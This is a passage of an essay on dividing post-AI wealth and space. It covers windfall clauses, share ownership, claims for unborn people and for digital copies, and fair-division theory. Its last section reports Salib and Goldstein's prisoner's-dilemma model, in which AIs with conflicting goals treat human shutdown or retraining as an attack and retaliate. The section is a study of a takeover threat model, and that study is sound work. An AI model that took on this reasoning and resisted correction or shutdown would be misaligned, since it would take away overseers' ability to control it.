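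Suppose, for example, that world output is $100 trillion and that a firm owes 1 per cent of its first $1 trillion in profits and 20 per cent of anything above that. A firm with profits of $3 trillion would pay $410 billion, or about $50 for each person alive. That would be a large sum for charity, but it wouldn't replace anyone's wages. The payments could do that only if they grew with an exploding economy.

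Signing the clause has a low expected cost because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues use this to argue that American company directors, who must act in the company's interest, could lawfully agree to it. Firms will become less willing to sign as AI improves and a windfall becomes more likely. For a firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $400 billion, the expected cost is $400 million, but at one in ten it rises to $40 billion.

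OpenAI had a rule with a similar effect. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the rest would go to a nonprofit. Alexander recounts that OpenAI announced plans to restructure in December 2024, and that one investor said there was much talk of removing the cap. The company completed the restructuring in October 2025 and gave investors ordinary stock. Outsiders can't rely much on a limit that a company can drop as soon as it looks likely to matter. Under the Windfall Clause, the body that distributes the money would be a party to the contract, which should make the promise harder to abandon.

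### Spreading the shares more widely

Bostrom would leave the profits with shareholders and try to have many more of them. In his most detailed example, one publicly traded American company leads the development of AI. Individuals, pension funds and governments anywhere in the world may buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The American government promises not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes, and the company puts some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom does not choose between this version and one with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

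Bostrom compares open investment with a project owned by the American state. If a fraction *s* of people hold equal stakes and everyone else holds none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *s*. Americans make up 4.2 per cent of humanity, so even if they all had an equal stake in the national project, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which makes open investment slightly more equal on this measure.

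His figure for stocks is an estimate and may be too low. If one person in five owns stock and the Gini coefficient among these owners is 0.8, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.8), which is again 0.96. Trammell and Patel's figure for the United States alone is well over 0.9, and including billions of people elsewhere who own no shares would raise it.

The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. If all Americans had equal stakes in an American state project, no 1 per cent of humanity could hold more than 24 per cent of it. The richest 1 per cent now own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger fraction of its company shares. A pensioner in Norway would do much better under open investment than under an American state project, but the poorest 40 per cent of people, whose wealth averages about $700, would gain little directly from open investment.

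Bostrom replies that governments would tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens, and that states or charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. He also doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control. These points are reasonable, but the tax argument depends on taxes that Trammell and Patel expect to be hard to collect.

Control can be divided differently from profit. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and a thousand votes per share. If the thousand-vote shares made up 1 per cent of the total and one-vote shares made up the rest, the owners of the thousand-vote shares would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely held, but founders have little reason to arrange this.

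Two of the largest AI developers already separate share ownership from control. Anyone can buy stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, or in Meta, but Bostrom acknowledges that a small group holds the controlling stake in each.

A foreign government that bought a tenth of either company's stock on the open market would therefore have a claim to income but little influence over decisions. The American government can also restrict foreign investors' voting rights in defence companies, and may come to treat AI companies the same way. Both limits weaken part of Bostrom's argument, because he hopes that rivals will be more willing to rely on another party's AI company if they have some say in what it develops. The controlling owners may still use their power to protect the public, but everyone else has to trust them to do so.

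### The case for respecting existing holdings

Bostrom gives practical reasons for starting from present ownership. Courts, companies and governments already know how to protect property, whereas a scheme invented for AI would be untested and might fail under strain. If powerful people everywhere own shares, they have a personal reason to defend the law that protects those shares. This approach could also begin at once, while a new international body might take decades to set up.

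This continuity argument has a more general form. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for policies that become more attractive as superintelligence approaches, whatever a person's ideology. They consider the private interests of influential actors, among other standpoints, and one of their aims is to reduce turbulence. Leaving existing holdings alone serves both those interests and that aim, because nobody powerful has to give anything up. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow, such as telling two rivals to attack each other. Advising people to grab what they can before the transition fails that test, but letting everyone keep what they have seems to pass.

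Nobody owns the stars yet, so dividing them equally would take nothing from anyone, as Peterson and colleagues argue. Dividing them by wealth would give the wealthy a larger share of something they don't already own, and respect for existing property is no reason to do that.

The better argument for unequal shares is that powerful people may block a plan that gives them no more than anyone else, but a small concession might be enough to win them over. Suppose a tenth of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars were divided in proportion to wealth and the rest equally. A person with no wealth would get about 11 stars, only a tenth less than under equal division. A person with $1 million would get about 33, and one with $1 billion more than 22,000. Whether a billionaire would accept that depends on what he expects to get without a deal.

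Others object to the present distribution of holdings. A commenter on the forum thread for *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would accept the model only if existing owners' stakes were "massively diluted or redistributed". That would make the division fairer but destroy the security that Bostrom wants to offer investors. A reader of the forum post *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that great inequality would grow, because the rich would use their property to obtain favourable laws and take more from everyone else. If so, protecting today's holdings may not bring the stability that its supporters expect.

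### Giving everyone a claim that they may sell

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, combines a wide initial distribution of resources with a market in which existing wealth counts. Although written by forecasters, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and allow superintelligence only in 2040. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group left galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington, and covered them in an epilogue and a supplement on space.

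Under one proposal, everyone would receive claims on space, which they could sell for assets on Earth, possibly after a waiting period. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that each person's claims would average a ten-billionth of everything within reach, which is about two galaxies by Ord's count. The supplement considers releasing space in stages, and the epilogue describes a plan to reserve a tenth for people who behaved altruistically.

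Owners could largely do as they liked with their territory, subject to rules against slavery and torture. The same commenter dislikes the idea of religious or political fanatics owning large parts of the universe. Another replied that agreements to live and let live have worked better than the religious wars before them.

In the scenario, space is divided after superintelligence exists, and with its advice. The division can wait because the agreement on chips is meant to stop either country from winning in the meantime. A co-author wrote in the same discussion that people should by then mostly be leaving such questions to the AIs, and that the epilogue is an attempt to show concretely what the solutions might look like.

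Critics disagree about who would end up with the claims. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, which favors banning all sales, objects that the epilogue itself shows the wealthy in control, because they can buy claims with their assets on Earth. The commenter who described the claims doubts that Earth has enough money to buy out more than a small minority of holders.

By today's figures, either could be right, depending on the price of a claim. If people spent all the world's wealth on eight billion equal claims, each would sell for about $56,000, and nobody could buy more than a small part of the total. But the 26 people with over $50 billion together own about $2.7 trillion, and could buy every claim at $340 each. All the billionaires together could pay about $1,700 per claim, more than twice the average wealth of the poorest 40 per cent.

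A family with no wages and no savings might well accept such an offer. People in the scenario are under less pressure to sell, because a citizen's dividend pays each of them $25,000 a year from 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. The buyers would also be richer by then, but owners who could live comfortably without selling could refuse. This is a problem for pre-allocation, because governments that handed out saleable claims today would be giving them to people without such a dividend, and many would probably sell within months.

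## The claims of people not yet born

A child born the day after the division would have no claim of its own and would receive only what its parents or other owners chose to give it. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, people without an original share would outnumber the eight billion recipients in a little over 60 years, even if none of the recipients had died.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised this problem in a forum post on how to divide resources if the arrival of superintelligence goes well. He argued that equal shares for everyone now alive would lead to a moral catastrophe, partly because they would make the living "oligarchs over future people". He spent only a sentence on the point, but his argument seems to need five premises:

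1. The division covers nearly everything that anyone will ever be able to use.
2. It is permanent.
3. Most of the people who will ever live are born after it.
4. Those people can get what they need only from the owners, because AI has made their labour worthless.
5. It is wrong for one group to have that much power over another, even if it uses the power kindly.

A plan's designers can choose how much it covers and how long it lasts. Inheritance Day would divide everything permanently, so the argument applies to it in full. A plan that divided only the solar system, or that expired, would leave later people something to claim.

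The premise about labour matters most because, if people can no longer live by working, as Peterson and colleagues expect, anyone born without property will depend on people who own it.

The premise about power is easier to dispute, because eight billion owners are not much like an ordinary oligarchy. A newcomer who disliked one owner's terms could look for another, and owners might compete for residents, as Alexander suggested. But a child can't choose among owners, and moving between stars takes years. *AI 2040*'s rules against slavery and torture would give some protection. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* notes, though, that according to the scenario's supplement on space, even a superintelligent AI might have to think hard about exactly where those limits lie. Someone who grows up on an owner's planet and can't afford to leave might not count as a slave but would still have little freedom.

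In a separate forum discussion, a commenter compared equal shares for the living to the American colonists of 1700 dividing up all their country's future wealth. The colonies had about 250,000 inhabitants then, and the United States has about 340 million now. The equality would soon have disappeared, because some families would have split their holdings among many children while others left everything to the eldest son. The comparison ignores the people who already lived in America, which is a serious omission there but probably not in the case of space. The other participant replied that the living have a special position because they control which new people come into existence. On this view, anyone who creates a person should provide for that person, which was also Drexler's rule.

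### A veil over one's date of birth

One reader of Hubinger's post defended equal shares for the living. The reader saw nothing wrong with a "tyranny of the present", since people now alive can be expected to pursue what they value. The reader argued that utilitarians, who give equal weight to the welfare of present and future people, could provide for future people out of their own shares. Demanding that others contribute too would be a refusal to cooperate, and would invite others to refuse in return. Hubinger had also worried that equal shares would encourage people to have as many like-minded children as possible before the division. The reader thought there was too little time left for that to matter much.

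Another commenter replied with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. The commenter argued that even a selfish person would not give everything to people born early if they might be born late themselves.

Suppose one person in ten is born early, and there is one unit of resources for every person who will ever live. Suppose also that the value of a share rises with its square root, so a share four times as large is only twice as good. Someone behind the veil of ignorance has a one in ten chance of being born early.

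| Rule | Early person's share | Late person's share | Expected value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early keep everything | 10 | 0 | 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32 |
| The early give away a tenth | 9 | 1/9 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.60 |
| Equal shares for all | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The result depends on each additional unit of resources being worth less to a person than the one before. If twice the resources were exactly twice as valuable, all three rules would have an expected value of 1. The critic of *AI 2040* discussed earlier believes that years of life grow in proportion to the resources a person owns. Anyone who believes this can still object to leaving people with nothing, but cannot argue that a self-interested chooser behind the veil would refuse the gamble.

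The defender of equal shares for the living refused to reason from behind the veil. The reader accepted one argument for helping a stranger, that if the roles were reversed, the stranger would be using similar reasoning to decide whether to help you. But this argument requires the two positions to be alike, and people born late may have altered themselves so much that no present person could have been one of them and still been the same person. The reader thought the case was stronger for helping people who might have been born early but never were. If there were a sound argument for giving more weight to future people, an AI acting for its owner would discover it and act on it, so nobody needs to make a commitment now.

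Another commenter replied that people can keep their present loyalties behind the veil. The commenter thought the chance of being early should depend on how much influence one's decisions have, and expected most of that influence to come before the first ships leave for other stars. In the example, equal shares beat keeping everything only if the chance of being early is below about 32 per cent, so weighting the chances by influence could reverse the result. However, this weighting is a strange way to test for fairness because it gives the most say to the people with the most power.

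Much of this disagreement comes from treating the veil of ignorance as an appeal to self-interest. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the device famous, used it to exclude arguments that depend on knowing one's own position, because that position is largely a matter of luck. Someone who could never have been born in the year 3000 can still ask whether people born then would have reason to accept the rule. The point about symmetry is therefore a good answer to the self-interested version of the veil but not to Rawls's.

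The suggestion that utilitarians should draw on their own shares has a different weakness, because it assumes that the living are entitled to divide everything among themselves.

### Leaving enough for others

The homesteading principle that Drexler cited lets people claim land by working it. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke limited this to cases where there was "enough, and as good, left in common for others". He could assume there was plenty of land because he thought of America as nearly empty.

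Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered what happens once the land runs out. Suppose Z is the first person to find none left. Then Y, who took the last piece, broke Locke's condition that enough and as good be left for others. X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing that Y could rightfully take, so X broke it too. The same reasoning goes back to the first person who claimed any land. If people not yet born count among those others, a strict reading of the condition may forbid anyone to take a permanent share of space.

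Nozick preferred a weaker condition, under which taking something is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had remained unowned. Owners of space could easily meet this condition, because a person born into an undeveloped galaxy would have only bare rock and starlight, and a modest allowance on a developed planet would probably be better. In "The Institution of Property" (1994), David Schmidtz went further and argued that latecomers usually do best of all, because earlier owners have cleared the land and built on it, and because people tend to ruin what they hold in common. His argument applies fairly well to space, where stars use up their fuel whether or not anybody owns them. But it doesn't address Hubinger's objection, which was about power rather than how well off later people would be.

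Left-libertarians agree with Nozick that people own themselves but hold that everyone has some equal claim to natural resources. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of all natural resources. Owners would pay that value into a global fund, from which everyone would draw the same amount.

It is hard to say who counts as "everyone". If the fund is divided among all the people who will ever live, nobody knows how many there are, and with no limit on their number each share shrinks towards nothing. If it is divided only among the living, everyone born afterwards gets no share. Steiner holds that the unborn have no rights against people who die before they exist. But he also denies that owners have a natural right to bequeath property, so what they held returns to the common stock when they die. On his view, each share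 from Inheritance Day would last only for its holder's lifetime.

Steiner and Peter Vallentyne address this difficulty in "Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice" (2009), and much of their argument depends on whether someone who doesn't yet exist can hold a right. Vallentyne prefers a different measure of equality, in which resources are divided to give people equal opportunities for well-being. This gives more to people with greater needs, but it makes the claims of later people even harder to estimate, because nobody knows what they will need.

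Michael Otsuka suggested in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) that each generation must ensure that, when it dies, resources at least as valuable as those it took become unowned again. Under this rule, an owner who had burned half the fuel in a star would have to leave behind the star and something else to make up for the lost value.

### Just savings and the non-identity problem

Rawls asked what one generation should leave to the next, which need not be an equal share. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he thought that imagining a meeting of everyone who will ever live stretched fantasy too far, so the parties to his imagined agreement all belong to one generation but don't know which. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing they agree to can change that, so purely self-interested parties would save nothing.

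Rawls first addressed this by assuming that the parties care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he instead asked the parties to choose a savings rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. In both versions, people must save until just institutions are secure. After that, they need only preserve what they have.

Under this principle, the living could own far more of space than people born later. Rawls would probably have objected less to that inequality than to the dependence it could create, with most people in the galaxy living by permission of the original owners' heirs. He wanted property to be widely spread and favoured taxes on inheritance, so that large fortunes would not undermine equal political liberty. Such dependence would be hard to reconcile with that aim, even if those people lived comfortably.

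All these views seem to depend on the assumption that a bad division would harm particular future people. Derek Parfit challenged this assumption with the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a couple had conceived a child even a month later, that child would have been a different person, from a different egg and sperm. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations entirely different people exist. Parfit imagined a society that uses up its resources and leaves its distant descendants poorer. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has harmed none of them, because they would not have existed under a more careful one.

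Dividing up all of space would certainly affect who has children and when. Someone born in 2300 who owns no star could not complain that an equal division would have made her better off, because under that division somebody else would have been born instead. A child already conceived when the division took place would have grounds to complain, since it would have existed either way and missed a share by a few months.

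Parfit still saw an objection to using up the resources. He thought that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead, even though no individual loses. That principle would support a reserve for later people. Its implications are much less clear when the number of people also changes, as it surely would here, and Parfit never found a theory that satisfied him for those cases. Some would add that a person can have a right to a share even if she would never have been born had that right been respected.

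### Dividing with people who have yet to arrive

Suppose people born later have an equal claim to resources. Computer scientists have studied how to share resources fairly with claimants who arrive later, mainly for data centres, where jobs come in at different times and need different mixtures of memory and processing power. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) considers claimants who arrive one at a time and never leave. Whoever divides the resources knows how many claimants will come but not what they will want, and can't take back anything already given.

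They wanted a division to be envy-free at every stage and to avoid waste. Avoiding waste means that when *k* of the *n* claimants have arrived, no way of sharing out *k*/*n* of each resource would make one of them better off and none worse off. They proved that no method can always meet both requirements if there are at least three claimants and two resources.

Their proof uses a case with three claimants, which could just as well be about energy and metal in space. A's projects need nine units of energy for each unit of metal, measuring both as fractions of the total supply. B's need nine units of metal for each unit of energy. Once A and B have arrived, they may use two-thirds of each resource. Suppose A gets a fraction *x* of the energy and B gets the same fraction of the metal. B's projects also need a little energy, so the two of them together use

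*x* + *x*/9 = 2/3, which gives *x* = 3/5.

If they split things less evenly, one of them must get even more than 3/5. C then arrives and wants the same mixture as A. At most 2/5 of the energy is left, so C envies A. With the even split, C gets exactly one-third.

C gets a third, which is an equal share among three claimants, but none of the gain that A and B made from wanting different things, because they divided that gain before C appeared. If all three had been present from the start, each could have had 9/19, or about 47 per cent, of the resource it needs most.

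Kash and colleagues devised two compromises. One lets newcomers envy earlier arrivals but gives nothing more to anyone a newcomer envies. The other holds back enough that every later arrival can be satisfied without envy, whatever they turn out to want. In the example, the methods give these fractions of each claimant's main resource:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of everything to each on arrival | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
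| Avoid waste, allow some envy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hold back enough to prevent envy | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Both compromises were also tested on records of jobs from a Google computing cluster, with 20 and with 100 claimants. Holding resources back was worse for the worst-off claimant early on, but by the time the last claimant arrived, it had given the worst-off close to the best possible share. The total amount claimants received was nearly the same under both compromises, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to provide for later people.

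But the method requires a value for *n*, and nobody knows how many people will ever live. If there is no limit to their number, equal shares, however small, would eventually add up to more than the whole. Later people could still each get something if the shares kept shrinking, but the shares would then be unequal.

A definition of fairness can also allow people to leave nothing for those who come later. The computer scientist Toby Walsh studied how to divide a cake among people who arrive, take a piece and leave. One of his requirements was that nobody should envy anyone who arrives later. According to Kash and colleagues, Walsh pointed out that giving the whole cake to the first person would satisfy all his requirements. Hubinger's oligarchs would also satisfy them.

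The difficulty is much smaller if the divider may take things back. *Redividing the Cake* (2016) assumes that existing holders help to support new arrivals. If 99 claimants share a single uniform resource equally and another arrives, each of the 99 gives up 1% of their share, and all 100 end up with equal amounts. The divider may not need to do this for every arrival. *Controlled Dynamic Fair Division* gives a method for cases where the divider can disturb existing holders only occasionally. Under this method, fairness declines slowly (logarithmically) as the longest run of arrivals without redistribution grows.

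*Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (2018) notes that when people arrive one by one and also have different tastes, an envy-free or even a proportional division may not exist. It looks instead for ways to minimise the greatest dissatisfaction. Recent work often assumes some knowledge of the latecomers. *Single-or-Sample* (2026), for example, draws each new arrival's tastes from a known list of types with known probabilities. This is a lot to assume about people born ten thousand years from now, though it may be reasonable for computing jobs.

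The easiest way to be fair to people born later is to take back some of what was already divided, but permanent titles rule that out. Some resources therefore have to stay undivided, and someone has to look after them.

### Who controls what is left

Four arrangements for later people appear in the proposals or follow from the philosophy above, and they put different people in charge.

| Arrangement | What a later person receives | Who controls the undivided part |
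|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from parents | Whatever the parents leave | Nobody, as the owners already have everything |
| Common reserve | A share at birth or in adulthood | Trustees or governments, chosen by people already alive |
| Release in tranches | A share of any tranche released in their lifetime | Whoever guards the remainder between releases |
| Shells of 1,000 light-years | A chance to compete or take part in later rounds | The body that runs each round, or settlers who get there first |

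**Inheritance** makes parents bear the consequences of their own choices, which Drexler considered its great merit, but their children bear them too. Suppose the members of two groups start with 25 stars each and marry within their group. If every couple in one group has four children, each person's holdings halve with each generation, and after ten generations each descendant has about a fortieth of a star. If every couple in the other group has one child, holdings double with each generation, and each descendant has 25,600 stars. The two groups' descendants would then differ in wealth by a factor of about a million, though they had no part in any of these decisions.

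Inheritance also requires owners to die. *Introducing Plan A* supposes that people will probably have conquered ageing by 2100. If so, children might wait indefinitely to inherit, living on gifts in the meantime.

**A common reserve** would treat children of large and small families alike. Suppose people alive today took half of the Milky Way's 200 billion stars, or 12.5 each, and a trust kept the other half to give 12.5 to every newborn. At today's birth rate, the trust would run out of stars after about 60 years. If it instead lent stars for life, as Otsuka's rule suggests, it could provide 10 each to a steady population of ten billion for as long as the stars burned. But this again depends on people dying and returning them.

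The trustees would have unusual freedom, because most of the people they served would not exist yet and could not complain. Norway saves its oil income in a fund for present and future generations, but the parliament of the day decides how much to spend. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire after a fixed period unless renewed. Such a clause would let later people replace bad trustees of the reserve. It would also give the most powerful people of the time a regular opportunity to take the reserve for themselves, unless the original agreement specified what would happen to the stars if nobody renewed it.

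The *AI 2040* supplement considers **releasing space in tranches**, with 10 per cent distributed now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. Officials can count the claimants at each date, so nobody has to forecast how many people will ever live. The first tranche would give each living person about two and a half stars in the Milky Way. By Ord's figures, only about 300 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would become unreachable in the century before the second tranche.

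The later dates have two drawbacks. If each gap were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth and last tranche would come after about ten billion years, when most of the galaxies reachable today would be too far away unless someone had set out for them earlier. Many generations would also miss out, because people with lifespans like ours could live and die thousands of years from the nearest release.

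Counting the population again at each date brings back the problem that made Drexler prefer a single distribution. The fast-growing group in the earlier example, which starts at 1 per cent of humanity and doubles every 25 years, would collect about 14 per cent of the second tranche. Digital minds could copy themselves far faster than that. Capping each family's total would discourage such growth, but would again leave some children with less than others.

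The same critic of *AI 2040*'s permanent inequality suggested allocating space in **shells**, as a quick first idea. Society would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later competition or civic process. Judging by the density of stars near the Sun, the first allocation would contain roughly 10 to 20 million stars, less than 0.01 per cent of those in the Milky Way. There would be one star for every 400 to 800 people now alive, so they would have to own stars jointly or divide each one's output.

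In evenly filled space, volume grows with the cube of distance, so the second shell would be seven times as large as the first allocation and the third 19 times as large. The shells would grow more slowly in the Milky Way, which is a fairly thin disc, but the living would still get a tiny part of the total. They would lose little by waiting, because no ship could reach the second shell in less than 1,000 years. Under dated tranches, by contrast, owners might receive stars that they could not visit for millions of years.

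The critic would correct mistakes between rounds and adjust the later rounds so that people who had used earlier winnings to enhance their own abilities did not always win again. A body on Earth might struggle to do either. Settlers at the edge of the first allocation could move into the next shell, and the news would take 1,000 years to reach Earth. An order to leave would take at least another 1,000 years to come back, and by then the settlers' descendants might have lived there for 80 generations.

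## New digital minds, copies and AI systems as claimants

Anyone with enough computers can copy a digital mind like any other program, so its copies could outnumber everyone else within weeks, while a human family would need centuries.

Suppose ten claimants each hold a tenth of all resources, and one of them is a digital mind that makes 90 copies of itself. If the rule is that everyone alive always has an equal share, each of the 100 minds now gets 1 per cent. The digital mind and its copies together hold 91 per cent, while the other nine claimants have each dropped from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If the digital mind had made only one copy, the two would together hold about 18 per cent.

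The others could protect themselves by copying too. If all ten make 90 copies each, every lineage again gets a tenth of the total, but that tenth is now split among 91 minds, so each mind gets 1/910. The ten have paid to run 900 extra minds and no lineage has a larger share than it started with, yet each lineage still has a reason to make more copies.

A one-time grant like Inheritance Day removes that reason to copy. The copier's lineage keeps its tenth however large it grows, and if its 91 members share equally, each has 1/910. But copies made before the date would still count as claimants. Drexler's remedy for a baby boom was to move the date back a year, which works for humans because pregnancy lasts nine months. A single digital mind that doubled daily would become more than a million minds in 20 days, so officials might have to choose a date that falls before anyone could copy minds.

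The one-time grant has the opposite fault, because it gives the copies no claim of their own. They get 1/910 each only if the original is generous. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* why this dependence could be worse than a human child's. Owners who want the most work from their computers would often delete a digital mind and immediately run a newer model on the same hardware, so many minds that could have lived for a very long time would exist only briefly. Competition between copies could also push wages down to the cost of running them, which would leave them nothing to save.

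The copies might also get the vote. The lineage in the example would then have 91 of 100 votes, enough to repeal the one-time grant and replace it with equal shares per head. A settlement that fixes property but not voting rights therefore still leaves a way to gain a larger share by making copies.

### Minds that need less and enjoy more

Equal shares would be hard to defend even if nobody made copies. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could, in several ways, be what they call "super-beneficiaries", beings far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing.

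One is the energy needed to sustain a life. They imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Suppose a human and a digital mind divide 121 units of energy, and each unit gives the human one month of good life or the digital mind 120.

| Rule | Energy to the human | Energy to the digital mind | Human's months | Digital mind's months |
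|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal energy | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 7,260 |
| Equal months of life | 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Most months in total | 0 | 121 | 0 | 14,520 |

If both claimants were human and had the same needs, giving them equal energy would also give them equally good lives, and neither rule would reduce the total. Here the human gets half if equality means equal energy, almost everything if it means equally good lives, and nothing if people care only about the total.

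Digital minds might also enjoy life more than humans do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Designers could remove that imbalance, along with boredom. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, they could also build a mind whose only desire, that at least fourteen stars exist, is already satisfied. Some philosophers wouldn't count satisfying such an odd desire as a benefit, but Shulman and Bostrom's case doesn't depend on any one of these possibilities, because on most accounts of wellbeing at least one of them would make digital minds better off than us. They do assume that a suitably built computer could be conscious.

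A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person. Doubling its speed takes nearly twice the hardware, so running it faster gets no more thought out of each computer. But the mind can keep benefiting from extra computers long after a human would have run out of things to buy. This gives a single existing mind a claim to enormous resources, which matters to people who think we have no duty to create new minds.

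If the aim were simply to maximise wellbeing, digital minds should get everything. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. By a utilitarian standard, this is 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans would still be astronomically rich, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, this outcome may be at least 90 per cent as good as humans having everything.

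The bargain is attractive to anyone who expects to run out of uses for wealth, but it looks terrible to someone who thinks, like the critic of *AI 2040*, that years of life grow in proportion to resources. On that view, a ten-thousandth of the resources is worth about a ten-thousandth as much.

Humans would also have to keep their 0.01 per cent while outnumbered by cleverer minds. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom worry that this manufactures consent, but they note that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to chance. So designers can't be faulted merely for choosing a mind's preferences, though they can still be faulted for choosing ones that suit themselves.

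### Rules for making new minds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. So a similar limit on copying digital minds needn't be prejudice against computers.

They mention several possible limits. Makers could have to post a bond that covers a new mind's needs, or the state could ration permits. For elections, people who copied themselves could have to share their one vote with the copies, and the same idea would work for property. In the example with ten claimants, the rules give these results:

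| Rule | Lineage's share | Each copy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head, always | 91% with 90 copies | 1% |
| One-time grant | 10% | Whatever the original gives |
| Maker must give each copy 0.1% of the total | 10% | 0.1% |
| One claim per lineage, shared equally | 10% | 0.11% |
| Equal shares per head, with a limit of one copy | 18% | 9.1% |

**Compulsory endowment** makes copying expensive. An original with 10 per cent of the total would have to give up 9 per cent to make ninety copies, leaving it with 1 per cent. A copy with only the minimum couldn't make copies of its own. If the copies later come to differ, nothing needs to change, because each already has its own property.

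The rule works less well for temporary copies. Suppose a mind wants to do two jobs at once, so it copies itself for an afternoon and then deletes the copy. If the original gets the endowment back, it has a financial reason to delete a mind that might prefer to go on living. If it doesn't, few minds could afford to work this way. The endowment could also be too small, for example if richer minds bid up the price of energy.

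**One claim per lineage** seems natural when a copy has just been made. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy may be the same person running twice rather than a new person. But if one copy leaves for another star, the two may have different friends and aims after 50 years. If they still count as one claimant, somebody has to decide which of them controls the share. If the law gives them a claim each once they differ enough, a lineage can enlarge its share by making its members different, and nobody knows how much difference should count. Splitting the existing share when they part would be safer. This is much like an endowment, except that the copies have to wait until they part to receive it.

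**A limit on copying** gives every authorised mind a full share, so it doesn't matter if the copies diverge. An illegally made copy has done nothing wrong, but giving it a new share would reward its maker's lineage. Taking the share from the maker would be fairer, but that is compulsory endowment again. A limit on the number of minds also doesn't stop a maker from building one gigantic mind instead of many small ones.

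Compulsory endowment therefore seems the best of the three options. It adds a legal minimum to Drexler's rule for children, and it doesn't require a theory of when two copies become two people.

### Humans and AI systems in conflict

An AI system that already exists might be a party to the settlement or part of the property that the parties divide. Today's law treats it as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that treating AI systems as property is dangerous for humans, whether or not the systems can feel anything.

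One model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. The AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what we will do, and are strong enough to have some chance of defeating us but not to be sure of it.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans ignore AIs** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

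For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In the podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib said that in the peaceful outcome, the two sides might divide the reachable universe in half and leave each other alone.

Peace gives the two sides the highest combined payoff, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AIs have the same incentive to attack, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, which is less than they would get from peace. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

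Only the order of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack benefits the attacker, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war between two armed sides destroys the most. They think current law makes such a war more likely. A company will want to replace an AI whose goals differ somewhat from the company's, and the police would help if the AI resisted. The company benefits from a better product, but the AI's retaliation could harm everyone.

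Promising not to delete the AI might help, but threatening to punish it wouldn't, since it already expects to be shut down. Suppose humans keep making the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by letting the AI go.

But this depends on the payoffs. If an unanswered attack were worth only 3,999, humans couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the promise later, because everything the AI gains from it comes out of their own share. A grant of stars to AI systems would have the same weakness.

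### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because no court could enforce it against the winner. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as humans selling an AI computing time in return for a cancer treatment.

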